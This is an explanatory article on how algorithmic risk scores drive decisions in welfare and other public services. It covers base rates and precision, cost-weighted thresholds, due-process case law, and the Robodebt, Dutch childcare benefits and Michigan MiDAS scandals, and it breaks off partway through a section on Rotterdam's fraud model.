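# Algorithmic risk assessment in welfare, insurance, health care and policing, and how much human review its decisions need

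## How a risk score becomes a decision about a person

Algorithmic risk assessment uses a computer procedure to estimate how likely an outcome is for a particular person, so that an organisation can decide how to treat them. The estimate, called a risk score, is a number or a category such as "high risk". Welfare agencies use risk scores to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, insurers to set premiums or question a claim, and hospitals to identify patients who may be deteriorating. In the United States, judges consult them when deciding whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that found over 60% of Americans lived in places that used them for this purpose.

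Scores are sometimes wrong, and a wrong score can deprive a person of income, treatment or liberty. The usual safeguard is human review, in which someone with the power to change the outcome examines the individual case. How much review a decision needs depends partly on how the scoring works, because that determines how many mistakes reach the reviewer and which never do.

### One application in Amsterdam

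In mid-2023 Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model that scored every incoming application for welfare benefits. The city let outsiders examine the model closely, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run tests on its behalf. Its report, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, explains how the model worked.

The city wanted to know whether each applicant was entitled to the money. That isn't yet known for a new application, so the developers used old applications to train the model to reproduce the label "investigation worthy" from past investigations. The label was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. It was a loose proxy because, as the city admitted, the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect some groups than others,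 the scores could repeat that pattern.

The model combined 15 pieces of information into a score. They included the applicant's housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public Dutch database. If an application scored above 0.56, the threshold the city had set, an enforcement employee checked whether it deserved investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. A third employee, in another department, granted or refused the benefit. Applications below the threshold went through ordinary processing, where staff could still refer them for investigation.

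Organisations use proxies of this kind wherever they score people. Police data record arrests, which miss the crimes nobody observed and reflect officers' choices about whom to arrest. Health systems have used a patient's future costs in place of medical need. Liu and colleagues argue that this is less naive than it looks, because institutions collect data for their own operations, such as billing, and developers have to work with those data.

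Even the label "fraud" can rest on a judgement. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong information, could reasonably be expected to know that it mattered, and is suspected of intent. No conviction is required. The National Audit Office, the government's auditor, disputes some related labels. According to its *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department sometimes records undeclared income from other benefits as the claimant's error, although the department's own records show those benefits. A model trained on these labels would count as claimant error some mistakes that the auditor attributes to the department.

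### Four kinds of system

Smart Check was a statistical predictor. Many systems that affect people's benefits or liberty are something else, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules written by people, such as ending a claim when savings exceed a set limit. Data matching also belongs in this category. The software compares two sets of records, such as a benefit claim and a tax return, and flags discrepancies. These systems don't need to predict what anyone will do. They fail when a programmer mistranslates the policy, when a record is wrong, or when the form has no field for an important fact. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes an American case in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

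Statistical prediction derives the rule from past cases. The developers choose what to predict, and a fitting procedure, which can be as simple as a regression, sets how much weight each piece of information carries. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) treat decisions built this way as a distinct category, and would presume any such system illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. An agency may use statistical prediction alongside fixed criteria. *Prevention and Compliance algorithms*, from SVB, the Dutch body that pays state pensions, describes one tool that checks people against lists of risk criteria and another that predicts how likely it is that someone who believes they live alone counts as living with another adult under the rules.

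Face matching identifies people but makes no predictions about them. The software compares one photograph, such as a still from a shop camera, with a stored set and scores how similar the faces are. Like risk assessment, it applies a threshold to the score, but an error typically harms a stranger who looks like the suspect.

Language models, the newest of the four, read the documents in a file and write a summary or draft a recommendation. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the directive that covers federal departments' use of fraud scores and facial recognition also covers summaries of client information and chatbots that recommend a course of action to officers. A drafting tool may not produce a number, in which case there is no threshold to adjust and no easy way to count wrong flags. The error may be that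 the summary leaves out a letter, which the official will discover only by opening the file.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When a system flags people, four terms describe its errors. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged as having the condition the system looks for, such as fraud. A false negative is a person who has the condition but is not flagged. The base rate is the share of people scored who have the condition, and precision is the share of people flagged who have it.

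Suppose 2% of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, so 2,000 are fraudulent and 98,000 are honest. A system that flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 10% of the honest ones would flag 1,600 fraudulent and 9,800 honest claimants, or 11,400 in all. Its precision, the share of flagged claimants who are committing fraud, would be 1,600 divided by 11,400, or about 14%. About six out of seven flagged claimants would be honest, and the system would miss 400 fraudulent ones.

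This is not an especially bad system. It flags a fraudulent claimant eight times as readily as an honest one. But there are 49 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, and a small share of a very large group outnumbers a large share of a small group. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the relation as a formula, where LR (the likelihood ratio) is how many times more often the system flags true cases than others:

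precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (1 / LR))

With a base rate of 0.02 and a likelihood ratio (LR) of 8, 14% of flags are again right. For half the flags to be right at that base rate, the LR would have to be 49. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it keeps people in the same order and separates them no better. Pollanen's formula makes no assumption about who or what flags people, so it applies equally to a caseworker who picks files by instinct.

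Overall accuracy hides the problem. The system in the example classifies 89.8% of claimants correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would be correct for 98%. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns against relying on overall accuracy alone. Its *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) recommends measuring precision and the share of true cases found.

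The base rate also depends on how the condition is defined. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that fraud took 2.2% of benefit spending in the year to March 2026. Counting claims instead of money, and including overpayments from any cause, it found 21 in 100 claims overpaid for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and 3 in 100 for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. If the example system kept its 80% and 10% rates, its precision would be 68% for Universal Credit and about 20% for Personal Independence Payment. The 68% would overstate the chance that a flagged person had committed fraud, because many of the overpayments would be honest mistakes or the department's own errors.

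A hit rate means little without the base rate. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims checked in 2024-25 under Targeted Case Review, a programme of checks on Universal Credit, were incorrect. The official sample finds roughly the same share of claims overpaid. The two exercises use different methods, so the comparison is rough and can't show on its own that the selection did no better than chance.

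### Moving the threshold

An organisation that dislikes these results can move the threshold. The table uses the same 100,000 claimants and adds two invented thresholds, one lower and one higher.

| Threshold | Fraudulent people flagged | Honest people flagged | Precision | Fraudulent people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,900 (95%) | 29,400 (30%) | 6% | 100 |
| Original | 1,600 (80%) | 9,800 (10%) | 14% | 400 |
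| Higher | 1,000 (50%) | 1,960 (2%) | 34% | 1,000 |

Raising the threshold spares 7,840 honest people but misses 600 more fraudulent claimants, or about 13 people spared for each fraudulent claimant missed. Lowering it catches another 300 fraudulent claimants but flags 19,600 more honest people, about 65 for each one caught. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models the effect of stricter thresholds and finds a range in which precision levels off or rises more slowly, because the system is by then missing true cases as well.

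The best row depends on how bad each error is, so statistics alone cannot identify it. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a method for weighing the two errors in medical treatment. Let H be the harm of acting against someone who lacks the condition, M the harm of missing someone who has it, and p the probability that this person has it. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, and not acting has an expected harm of p × M, so acting is better when p exceeds H / (H + M). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly investigating an honest family is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold is 0.9.

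*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports, from a search of the later literature, that organisations have generally not based their thresholds on that result. Budgets often determine the threshold instead. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by score and referred those at the top for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average. Under such a rule, whether a person is investigated also depends on everyone else's score and on how many investigations the city can carry out.

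The formula also requires the score to be a true probability, which it often isn't. More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", but staff had flagged only around 7% of the city's beneficiaries. A score of 0.56 therefore did not mean a 56% chance that something was wrong. Lighthouse Reports concluded from the pilot's results that the threshold had been too low and the model had flagged too many people.

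### Where people stand in the process

Whoever sets the threshold makes the most far-reaching human choice in the process, without seeing any individual files. After that, people can be involved in checking a flag, making the decision, and hearing an appeal, which the affected person must start after the decision.

Checking flags can help a great deal if the reviewers are skilled. Suppose reviewers in the worked example clear half of the 9,800 honest people who were flagged, and never clear a fraudulent one by mistake. Precision rises from 14% to 25%. If they clear nine in ten, it rises to 62%, with 980 honest people still under suspicion. Review doesn't catch the 400 fraudulent people the system missed, because their files never reach the reviewers. Those 400 benefit from being missed, but in a hospital, where a flag brings help, the patients the system misses go without it.

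Organisations often describe their scores as advisory. Amsterdam states in its register entry that the algorithm "only advises" and that there is no automated decision-making. This is correct for the final decision to grant or refuse the benefit, but the investigation comes before that decision, and officials may already have entered the home of an applicant who is later granted the benefit.

A score can also determine the outcome when it is only advisory. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores to lenders but does not itself decide who gets a loan. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is already an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The amount of human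 review can also vary within one process. The ICO describes recruitment in which a manager weighs up the profiles of high scorers, while low scorers are rejected with one click that merely follows the score. Under Canada's guide, a score or recommendation put in front of an officer counts as partial automation even when the officer makes the final decision, so there is no need to establish how closely officers follow it.

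Officials defer to risk scores for several reasons, including lack of time and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Amsterdam drew up work instructions and trained its staff to guard against this bias. Liu and colleagues, however, mention a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker.

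## What makes a wrong decision grave

The stakes of a decision are what a person stands to lose if it is wrong, including how long the loss lasts and whether anyone can undo it. A poor suggestion about which employment programme suits a jobseeker may waste a few weeks, while a mistaken fraud finding may cause the same person to lose their home.

The stakes of a decision are separate from the probability of error. A system that wrongly refused insulin to 1 in 1,000 diabetics would have far higher stakes than one that sent mistaken overdue notices to 1 in 10 library users, despite its much lower error rate. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but each would do just as much harm. Stakes also depend on what the organisation does with the output. It could respond to the same score by sending a letter asking for a payslip or by stopping a payment that afternoon.

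### The dimensions of a loss

Severity is how much the loss harms the person who bears it. If two claimants each lose £200 a month by mistake, one may draw on savings while the other stops heating the flat in January. Kubitschek points out in *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* (1989) that losing a driving licence is worse for a kidney patient who must drive from a remote area to dialysis several times a week than for someone in a city who drives at weekends.

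Some losses are also harder to reverse. Suppose a hospital wrongly sends two patients to the back of a queue, one with a cataract and one with glaucoma. An operation six months late still restores the cataract patient's sight, but the glaucoma patient permanently loses some of his while he waits.

Duration matters separately from reversibility, because a reversible loss can still last for years. If an agency takes six years rather than a week to delete a fraud marker, the person may already have lost several tenancies and jobs because of it. Gilman (2026) argues in *Code and Consequences* that digital records have made fraud accusations permanent data points that can follow people for life.

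Harm can also build up while a person waits for a correction. Suppose a widow wins her appeal after five months and receives all the money the agency owed her, but by then she has borrowed at high interest and sold the car she drove to work. *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012) describes the real case of Cynthia McCahey, a mother of three in New York whose bank account was frozen in 1983 under the state's debt collection procedures, although it held only welfare money that creditors had no right to seize. She fell behind on rent and skimped on food during the four and a half months it took to regain access.

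How long an error lasts depends partly on whether the person affected can contest it. If two builders receive the same mistaken tax demand, one might forward it to an accountant, while the other pays because he cannot tell from the letter which record is in dispute.

The last dimension is the number of people affected. A rounding error might take £5 from one pensioner or from a million. Each pensioner loses the same amount either way, so this dimension applies to the whole system rather than to any single decision. Canada's federal rules use similar dimensions to sort automated systems into impact levels.

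### From costs to a threshold

The rule that Pauker and Kassirer derived for medical treatment applies to any choice between acting and not acting. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that the person has the condition. An organisation that wants to keep the expected cost down should act only if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly cutting someone's income does 9 units of harm and missing a fraud does 1, the threshold for cutting it is again a 0.9 probability of fraud. At a probability of 0.8, cutting the income has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and continuing to pay has an expected harm of 0.8, so the agency should keep paying even though the person is probably committing fraud. At 0.95, the expected harms are 0.45 and 0.95, so it should cut the income.

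A typical flag provides far less certainty than this. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, only 14% of the people flagged were committing fraud. Even if reviewers never cleared a fraudulent claimant by mistake, they would have to clear about 98% of the honest people flagged to raise that share to 90%. The flag alone would justify only an action, such as requesting a document, whose harm to an honest person is less than about a sixth of the harm of a missed fraud.

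*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, as well as money, but says that every cost must be measured from the same baseline. Costs can also differ from case to case. A bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of that payment, so it should be more suspicious of large ones. By the same reasoning, an agency that uses one threshold for every claimant ignores that a wrong decision can harm a kidney patient more than a weekend driver.

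Legal scholars have applied the rule to criminal trials since the 1960s. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, sets the harm of a wrongful acquittal at 1 and the harm of a wrongful conviction at *s*, which grows with the punishment. The threshold is then *s* / (*s* + 1). On his illustrative scale, 30 years in prison gives an *s* of 10 and a threshold of about 0.91. On the same scale, a court could impose a four-year sentence at a probability of guilt of only about 0.57, which shows how much the threshold depends on the choice of scale.

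The short formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm. Günther defends this assumption for criminal trials, arguing that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal are equally just. The assumption is harder to defend for welfare, where correctly cutting off a parent who committed fraud may leave children hungry. If that harm is half as bad as missing the fraud, the net value of catching the fraud falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold rises from 0.9 to 9/9.5, or about 0.95.

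### What the formula leaves out

The harm from a wrongful cut usually falls on one household, while millions of taxpayers share the loss from a missed fraud. The agency that sets the threshold may bear neither, or it may have to answer to its auditors for fraud but to nobody for hardship. If it counts only a third of the hardship, the nine in the example becomes three and the threshold drops to 0.75.

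It's also unclear whether anyone can compare such losses. The rule assumes that people can put numbers on outcomes and compare them between persons, as course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out. Even for criminal convictions, which lawyers have debated for centuries, there is no agreed ratio. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer, and *In Dubio Pro Reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) notes that Benjamin Franklin and others proposed much higher figures. A ratio of 10 puts the threshold at 0.91, and a ratio of 100 puts it at 0.99.

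Any threshold on a true probability implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, even if the organisation never states one. If Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 had applied to a true probability, it would have implied that wrongly investigating someone was only about 1.3 times as bad as missing a case worth investigating. If an organisation writes the ratio down, other people can at least object to it.

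The formula also includes only two options, but an agency can often keep paying while it finds out more. American constitutional law sets out in some detail when it must do so.

### Hearings before and after the cut

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In the late 1960s, New York City residents sued because officials could stop their welfare payments without notice. The city then began giving recipients seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing to a senior official. If that official upheld the decision, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

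In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their benefits are cut off, because an eligible person might otherwise lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who must spend their time finding food and rent is also less able to fight the decision. The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to receive reasons, state their case in person and be able to question witnesses. The person deciding had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original decision. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the state would have to keep paying people it believed ineligible, many of whom had no property from which it could ever recover the money.

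George Eldridge later asked for the same protection for disability insurance. According to the facts of his case on FindLaw, he had received benefits since 1968, and in 1972 he told the state agency on a questionnaire that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then decided that he was no longer disabled. His payments ended that July.

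In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of any extra safeguard. The third is the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard. Courts applying the test weigh the stakes separately from the probability of error and ask how much another safeguard would reduce that probability.

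The Court gave several reasons for treating disability benefits differently from welfare. Eligibility for disability insurance did not depend on need, so a recipient might have savings, a working spouse or a private pension, and could turn to other public assistance if these ran out. Disability decisions relied mostly on medical reports, while welfare decisions often depended on whether officials believed someone, which is hard to judge on paper. Disability recipients could also see a summary of the evidence and reply in writing before payments stopped. A hearing would therefore add less, and the Court expected nearly everyone to request one if payments continued in the meantime.

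It conceded that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year, and that people too disabled to work could hardly support themselves with a temporary job in the meantime. The parties also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. People who appealed after a failed request for reconsideration won 58.6% of the time, but reversals came to only 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% after leaving out those corrected at the reconsideration stage. None of these figures is the true error rate, because the first covers only people who chose to appeal and the other two count everyone who gave up as correctly refused.

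Justice William Brennan's dissent called the claim of limited hardship speculative. Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Welfare was also a weaker fallback than it looked, because the main federal programme for disabled people used the same definition of disability, so someone the agency had just declared fit would not qualify for it either. The majority acknowledged this in a footnote and pointed to food stamps and state and local aid.

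Kubitschek accepts the three-factor test but disputes the Court's factual assumptions. The Court had assumed that officials applied the law in good faith, but by the 1980s the Social Security Administration was refusing to follow appeal court rulings except for the individual who had won. Kubitschek also cites congressional studies in which two officials independently judging the same disability case agreed only slightly more than a quarter of the time. This casts doubt on the Court's view that these were routine decisions based on objective reports. Congress was also uneasy, and in 1983 it passed a temporary law that let recipients keep their benefits until a judge had heard their case.

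Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), makes the more basic criticism that the test concentrates on technique and neglects the values due process is supposed to protect. This is close to the objection that some losses can't be compared, since a court can list the interests on each side without having a common measure for them.

The answer can also change with technology. Parkin recounts that in 2005 a federal judge reconsidered the New York procedure that had left McCahey without money. By then, benefits arrived electronically with a tag showing their source, so a bank could check for protected money at negligible cost. The judge concluded that freezing accounts without that check no longer satisfied due process. But Parkin finds that benefit hearings have barely changed since the 1970s, even though agencies now cut people off through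 automated decisions that are hard to challenge.

### How sure the decision-maker must be

Hearings improve the evidence, and courts can also require stronger evidence before they act. The standard of proof sets how strong it must be, much like the threshold in the formula. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely than not, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 and treats the two errors as equally bad. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state could confine someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, because it gave great weight to the person's liberty. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court extended that standard in *In re Winship* (1970) to a 12-year-old boy accused of larceny, whom a family court had judged by the civil standard.

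Justice Harlan reasoned in a separate opinion in that case that a lower standard of proof frees fewer guilty people but convicts more innocent ones, so the choice of standard should reflect how bad society considers each error. This is the cost-based rule in words. Courts apply it less precisely than the formula would allow, using a few standards for broad classes of case, so a person accused of theft gets the same standard as one accused of murder.

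### Three hard cases

Suppose an agency wrongly deducts £60 from a tenant's benefit. The tenant misses part of the rent, the landlord goes to court, and the family loses its home. The agency may have had no way of foreseeing this, but it can estimate how often wrongful deductions lead to eviction. If 1 in 200 does, and eviction is 1,000 times as bad as simply losing £60, the average wrongful deduction is six times as bad as the loss of £60 alone. If failing to recover a genuine £60 overpayment is as bad as a tenant simply losing £60, the probability that the overpayment is genuine must then exceed 6/7, or about 0.86, to justify a deduction, rather than 0.5. For a tenant whom the agency knows to be in arrears, with a 1 in 10 chance of eviction, the threshold would be about 0.99.

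*Mathews v. Eldridge* supports the opposite view. The Court held that procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and Eldridge was arguably one of the exceptions. This approach is reasonable when an agency can't tell in advance who will be harmed most, but much less reasonable when it already has records of who is behind on rent.

Suppose a faulty formula takes £5 from each of a million people. Few will appeal over £5, so the error could run for years. The total loss is £5 million, the same as if 100 families had each lost £50,000, but hardly anyone would call the two equally bad. The total hides that difference, so it is better to report the loss per person and the number of people separately. The threshold stays the same, because repeating a decision multiplies both costs equally, but the remedy changes. Correcting the formula once would do more than a million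 hearings. Gilman argues more generally that individual hearings, though vital, cannot deal with the systemic harm that automated systems cause.

In the last case, a patient arrives with a suspected stroke, and either error can kill her. A clot-dissolving drug may save her if she has a clot but kill her if she is bleeding into the brain. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for giving the drug is a 0.5 probability of a clot, the same as if each error cost £5. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so it doesn't measure how grave the decision is.

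How much the hospital should spend on better evidence depends partly on how much harm a wrong decision does. Suppose a scan would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 40% to 10%. Among 100 such patients, it would prevent 30 wrong decisions. Preventing them would be worth £150 if each cost £5, but is worth far more when each may be fatal. The scan also takes time, and a stroke patient with a clot may die during the wait. A welfare agency can keep paying benefits while someone checks the file.

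## Welfare benefits and accusations of fraud

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used its Robodebt scheme to tell people that they owed money for benefits they had received years earlier, and it took the money from those who couldn't prove otherwise. Authorities in the Netherlands and Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Other agencies use algorithms only to choose whom to investigate, and they argue that this is safe because a caseworker makes the final decision.

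### Robodebt's averaging error

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records give one total from each employer for a whole period of work. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, used these totals to check the income people had reported. Its software divided each total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they failed to, the department decided that they owed a debt.

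Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, correctly reports no income, and receives the full A$600 a fortnight she is entitled to. Her employer's return shows A$13,000 for the year, which the system spreads evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. Someone earning A$500 would be entitled to only A$400, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits and raises a debt of A$2,600 that she does not owe.

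The tax record and the division in this example are both correct, but the average is wrongly treated as her income in a particular fortnight. If the employer had given the dates she worked, this false debt would disappear, but a casual worker whose hours changed every week could still get one. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher quoted by ANU Reporter, said experts had long known that many recipients' earnings vary over a year. Averaging sometimes favoured the recipient, but a person with irregular work had no reason to expect a correct result.

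The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by deducting from their current benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. It could also add a 10% penalty, which would have brought the woman's false debt to A$2,860.

### What Robodebt's staff could and could not do

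Centrelink had compared its records with tax data since 2004. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by Richard Glenn (2017), then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, explains that the older process found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 that looked riskiest. A discrepancy only started an inquiry, in which staff could use legal powers to get pay records from employers.

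Under the new system, the department planned 783,000 interventions in 2016-17. It could manage so many because it stopped asking employers for records and left recipients to find them. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although nobody had warned them to keep their payslips. The first letters didn't include the compliance team's phone number, and many people who complained to the Ombudsman hadn't realised that the system would average their income if they left fortnights blank.

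From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff applied the same new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. A person who follows a rule that averages income will produce the same false debt as a computer, so automation alone did not cause the error. The older process was safer because officers gathered evidence about the individual.

The department had a warning before the full launch. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes a pilot whose results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. The department called the claims incorrect but also introduced a manual check, which the commission took as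 tacit confirmation that some of them were right.

Outside review did not stop the scheme either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it. An appeal can protect the person who brings it while everyone else keeps paying. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information" available to the department. The Royal Commission later found that officials had deceived the Ombudsman's office and concealed 2014 legal advice that averaging might not be lawful.

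According to the same report, the department raised no debt in about 20% of cases after contact with the recipient. The Ombudsman thought critics were wrong to call this an error rate. It was the wrong measure, but it could also understate the scheme's errors, because people who never received the letter, or couldn't find a payslip from 2011, would not appear in the 20% even if they owed nothing.

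### The findings and the bill

Australia's government set up the Royal Commission in 2022. In its report the following year, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission considered the removal of the human element "a key factor" in the harm. Judging by the manual phase, the important human element was an officer with the time and authority to ask an employer for pay records.

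The commission also found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Caseworkers could not have fixed the policy by reviewing individual cases, because the policy itself had no legal basis.

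Many people told the Federal Court of Australia that they felt ashamed at being branded welfare cheats, and described hardship, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records a mother's account of her son, who took his own life after the government demanded repayment of a debt that she says he did not owe. The 2026 settlement includes a separate category for people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

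In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of cancelling the debts and refunding what it had taken. The judge who approved that settlement in June 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission disclosed thousands of further documents, which the claimants used to allege that officials had known or been recklessly indifferent. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share.

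People who choose a fixed payment will get A$1,750 if the government took money from them for an unlawful debt and they did not owe at least that much once staff recalculated it. Most others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Larger claims need individual assessment, with a cap of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between then and March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

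The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily puts its cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that staff should not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to. This rule would have limited the damage even if the averaging had continued.

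### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt treated everyone with a discrepancy the same way. The Dutch tax authorities, who pay an allowance towards childcare costs, used a model that picked out particular families. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship (DutchNews.nl, 2021). An applicant's citizenship status could therefore raise a family's score and lead to closer scrutiny, although it has no bearing on whether a parent has calculated childcare costs correctly.

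A civil servant had to review the high-scoring applications by hand, but wasn't told why the model had scored them highly. Suppose the applicant is a Moroccan mother. If the reviewer knew that her nationality had raised the score, they could discount it. Without that information, they can't check whether the score is justified, and may keep looking until they find something to support it, such as a missing signature.

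The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes and disproportionately from ethnic minorities, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. The punishments were severe because officials for years applied the law as if a parent who couldn't document part of the childcare costs was entitled to nothing. A family that had received €12,000 and couldn't account for €300 might have to repay the full €12,000.

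It is hard to say how much of the harm the algorithm caused. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model was only one of the ways officials selected parents, and that the extent of its role remains unclear. A fairer model would have distributed the accusations differently but left the repayment rule just as harsh, while a more lenient rule would have made biased selection much less damaging.

By the end of 2025, the recovery agency had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every parent it recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000. The average is about €40,400 and the total is over €1.7 billion, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. Some parents are still seeking payment for further losses.

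### Michigan's MiDAS

In Michigan, software made findings of fraud by itself. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to claimants whose records did not match. Those who failed to answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. Many had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked the online account where the questionnaire was sent. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, with interest, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

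Some claimants who sued said that MiDAS had also spread their quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt. But even a correct comparison of records could not have established fraud, which requires intent, because a mismatch can also result from an employer's typing error.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period and published the error rates. Of 40,195 findings made entirely by the software, 85% (about 34,000) were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement, 44% (about 10,000) were wrong.

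The error rate was roughly half as high in cases with some human involvement, but this comparison is not an experiment, and the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, staff may have been more likely to handle a case if the claimant had replied, and a reply could contain the information needed to clear them. "Some involvement" also does not mean that anyone examined the whole case. Even if human involvement caused the entire difference, almost half of the fraud findings made with it were still false. The state ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

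### Choosing whom to investigate

European welfare agencies commonly use scores earlier, to choose whom to investigate, and an official then decides whether the person has done anything wrong. In principle this avoids what happened in Michigan, because no one loses a benefit because of a score alone.

Rotterdam used a model of this kind from 2017 to 2021. It drew on 315 pieces of information about each welfare recipient, including age, gender, neighbourhood and command of Dutch. Some inputs were caseworkers' notes, such as comments on a person's appearance. The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by a short series of questions and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Its training data covered people the city had already investigated and gave deliberate fraud and innocent rule-breaking the same label.

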